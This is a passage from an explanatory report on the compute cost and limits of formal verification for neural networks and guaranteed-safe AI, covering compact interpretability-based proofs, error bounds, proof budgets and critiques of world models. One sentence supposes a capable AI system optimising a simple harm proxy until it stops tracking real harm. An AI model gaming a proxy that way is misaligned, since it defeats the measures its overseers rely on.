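The winner of the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics chips to calculate limits on what each layer can output. It splits the problem into cases only if those limits are too loose to prove the result. The tool supports many kinds of network, including the transformers behind language models, but Kaulen and colleagues call network verification an open problem. Language models have billions of parameters, and the properties people care about, such as never helping with a cyberattack, are much harder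 to write down than a limit on pixel changes.

The proofs can be so large that a computer runs out of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports methods that shrink them by 37–82% and cut checking time by up to 88%. These constant-factor reductions are useful but do little to offset exponential growth.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A proof about a network can be much shorter if it uses knowledge of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by trying to prove a lower limit on the accuracy of each of 151 very small transformers. They had trained each transformer to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

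The simplest proof runs the model on all 64^4 inputs, about 17 million, and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

The researchers then studied the models' internal calculations and found that each model gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. For a model of this type, it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To show that the model is right about 12, 50, 7, 30, for example, the proof checks simpler inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. If the model gets all the simpler inputs right, it must get 12, 50, 7, 30 right too.

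Even shorter proofs avoid looping over every group of three numbers. They replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out. In the table, v is the number of possible values (64), k is the length of the input (4) and d is the width of the model (32).

| Proof method | How the work grows | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
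| Run every input | v^(k+1) × k × d | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | v³ × k² | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid looping over groups of three | v² × k² + v² × d | 2 million | 70.2% |

Proofs that use an understanding of how the model works take far less compute, but they guarantee a lower accuracy. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, such a proof certifies an accuracy of only 70%, because it has to count a case as an error unless it can show that the model gets it right.

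With four numbers, even the longest proof would cost far less than a cent, because a v6e chip running at 40% of its peak speed would finish the 140 trillion operations in less than half a second. For ten numbers, the growth formula gives about 170 billion times as much work, and running every input would cost about $40 million at $2.18 per chip-hour. Checking inputs with up to three different numbers would take about six times as much work as before and still cost almost nothing. Exhaustive checking is infeasible for real language models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

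The shortcut doesn't carry over to those models because it relies on a known task and a single layer. Gross and colleagues identify a more general difficulty: small errors can build up. When they approximated several of the model's matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless.

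The worst-case error bound grows quickly with the number of layers. In a hypothetical network where each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound is 0.15 after four layers, about 41 after twelve and about 43 million after 32. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this without an argument for why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

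*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate such proofs, which people previously had to write by hand for each model and task. It derives a proof from the features found by a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features shared by all its layers. The researchers experimented mainly on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful limits for some individual layers but not for a whole model, and they write that the method isn't yet practical for large models.

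Cheap AI provers could help with the part of this work that people used to do by hand, such as finding a better way to combine errors. But most of the price of a Lean proof comes from searching for an argument that is then quick to check. If a network's behaviour has no short explanation, its proof has to work through an enormous number of cases, even with a better prover. The statement to be proved may also be false, since a trained network may misbehave on some inputs. The budget formula therefore can't give a share for this kind of guarantee, because nobody has a price to put into it.

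ARIA is looking for a way to avoid this problem. Ammann concedes in the thesis that it may not be feasible to find a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and favours certificates that are hard to find but much easier to check. One example is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If it always falls as the system runs, the system must settle down. A second neural network can learn such a function, and a verifier then confirms that it always falls. This approach suits controllers with a clear physical goal, but it is less clear what quantity would have to fall for a chatbot to be safe.

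*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed verification system that never certifies a falsehood cannot settle some sufficiently complex cases, however much compute it has. No such verifier could certify every safe AI system, though this doesn't rule out useful proofs about particular systems.

### Which input changes the share most

Because the formula multiplies and divides, a tenfold change in any input changes the share tenfold. Each input's effect on the share therefore depends on how far that input could plausibly vary. The table compares the lowest and highest values in the scenarios above.

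| Input | Low | High | High / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per proof | $0.01 | $26,000 | 2.6 million |
| Number of obligations | 1,000 (one monitor) | 31.5 million (every action for a year) | 31,500 |
| Total budget | $10 million | $77 million (ARIA's £59 million) | 8 |

Of the inputs to this estimate, the compute needed per proof varies most across theorems. It is also the input a developer knows least about in advance, because a theorem's difficulty often becomes clear only after a prover has failed to prove it.

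Within one kind of work, the number of proofs can affect the total cost more than the cost of each proof does. Program proofs in the published tests cost between $0.48 and $234 each on average, which is a difference of about 500 times. Verifying every action instead of verifying a monitor once multiplies the number of proofs by more than 30,000. Developers also control that choice, whereas they can do little about how hard a given theorem is.

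The price of a proof would have to fall from $200 by a factor of 630, or just over nine halvings, for a year of proofs to fit within the $10 million budget. That would take about four years if the price halved every five months and more than eight if it halved every eleven, and published comparisons are consistent with either rate. Using the monitor instead would bring the cost within the budget immediately, although its guarantee would be weaker than a proof about the consequences of each action.

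The total budget has the smallest effect in the table, but it isn't independent of the other inputs. A project with more obligations usually needs more specifications, engineers and reviewers, so its total budget also grows. Proof search's share can then stay the same while spending on proofs rises.

### Would cheap provers be enough?

Supporters of the programme argue that the effort of finding proofs was the main obstacle, and that AI is removing it. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, writes that formal methods never became standard in industry largely because they took too much time and expertise. AI can now do much of the searching for proofs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, predicts that coding agents will make verification practical for infrastructure that was previously too expensive to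 verify.

The measured costs support this view for software. Even with labour included, verifying xv6 cost about a seventeenth as much per line as verifying seL4. ARIA's decision to drop its own machine-learning work reflects the same view.

Critics can reply that cheap provers don't supply a world model or a specification, which are the harder parts. Supporters concede much of this. Ammann's letter says that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, is still hard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority but describes world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct. Dalrymple and colleagues explain why even a simple rule like "never give harmful advice" is difficult to formalise. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about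 borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable AI system optimises for it.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have several answers to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

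This answer is sound, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. If ε is one in a million and the system acts once a second, the guaranteed probability is about 92% after a day and almost zero after a year. Keeping that probability at 99% for a year would require an ε of about three in ten billion. The system might still be safe, since an error in the model needn't cause harm, but the proof would no longer show that it is. Spending more on proof search wouldn't help, because the weakness comes from errors in the model.

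Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the AI's predictions may exist only inside a black box, which is close to the bottom of their own scale for world models. A guarantee also has to hold in every situation the specification covers, while a dangerous plan has to work only once.

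Their most general answer is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over testing, where the assumptions are easy to overlook. But somebody still has to find out whether the assumptions are true, and proofs that take less compute don't reduce that work. In one of ARIA's earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

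AI could also make specifications cheaper. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose and criticise them and look for cases where two versions disagree, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that when models translate ordinary language into formal statements, the results are usually well formed but often don't mean what the person intended. A proof built on such a statement can create false confidence.

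The objection is weakest for software, where the world model can be small. ARIA's call restricts its main claim to attacks that work by sending data to a computer, because people can in principle describe everything a program may do in response. This excludes deceived employees, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks such as a chip's power use. ARIA cites estimates that the attacks it covers account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Free proof search would make those attacks much cheaper to prevent, but preventing the other 60–70% of the damage would require different defences.
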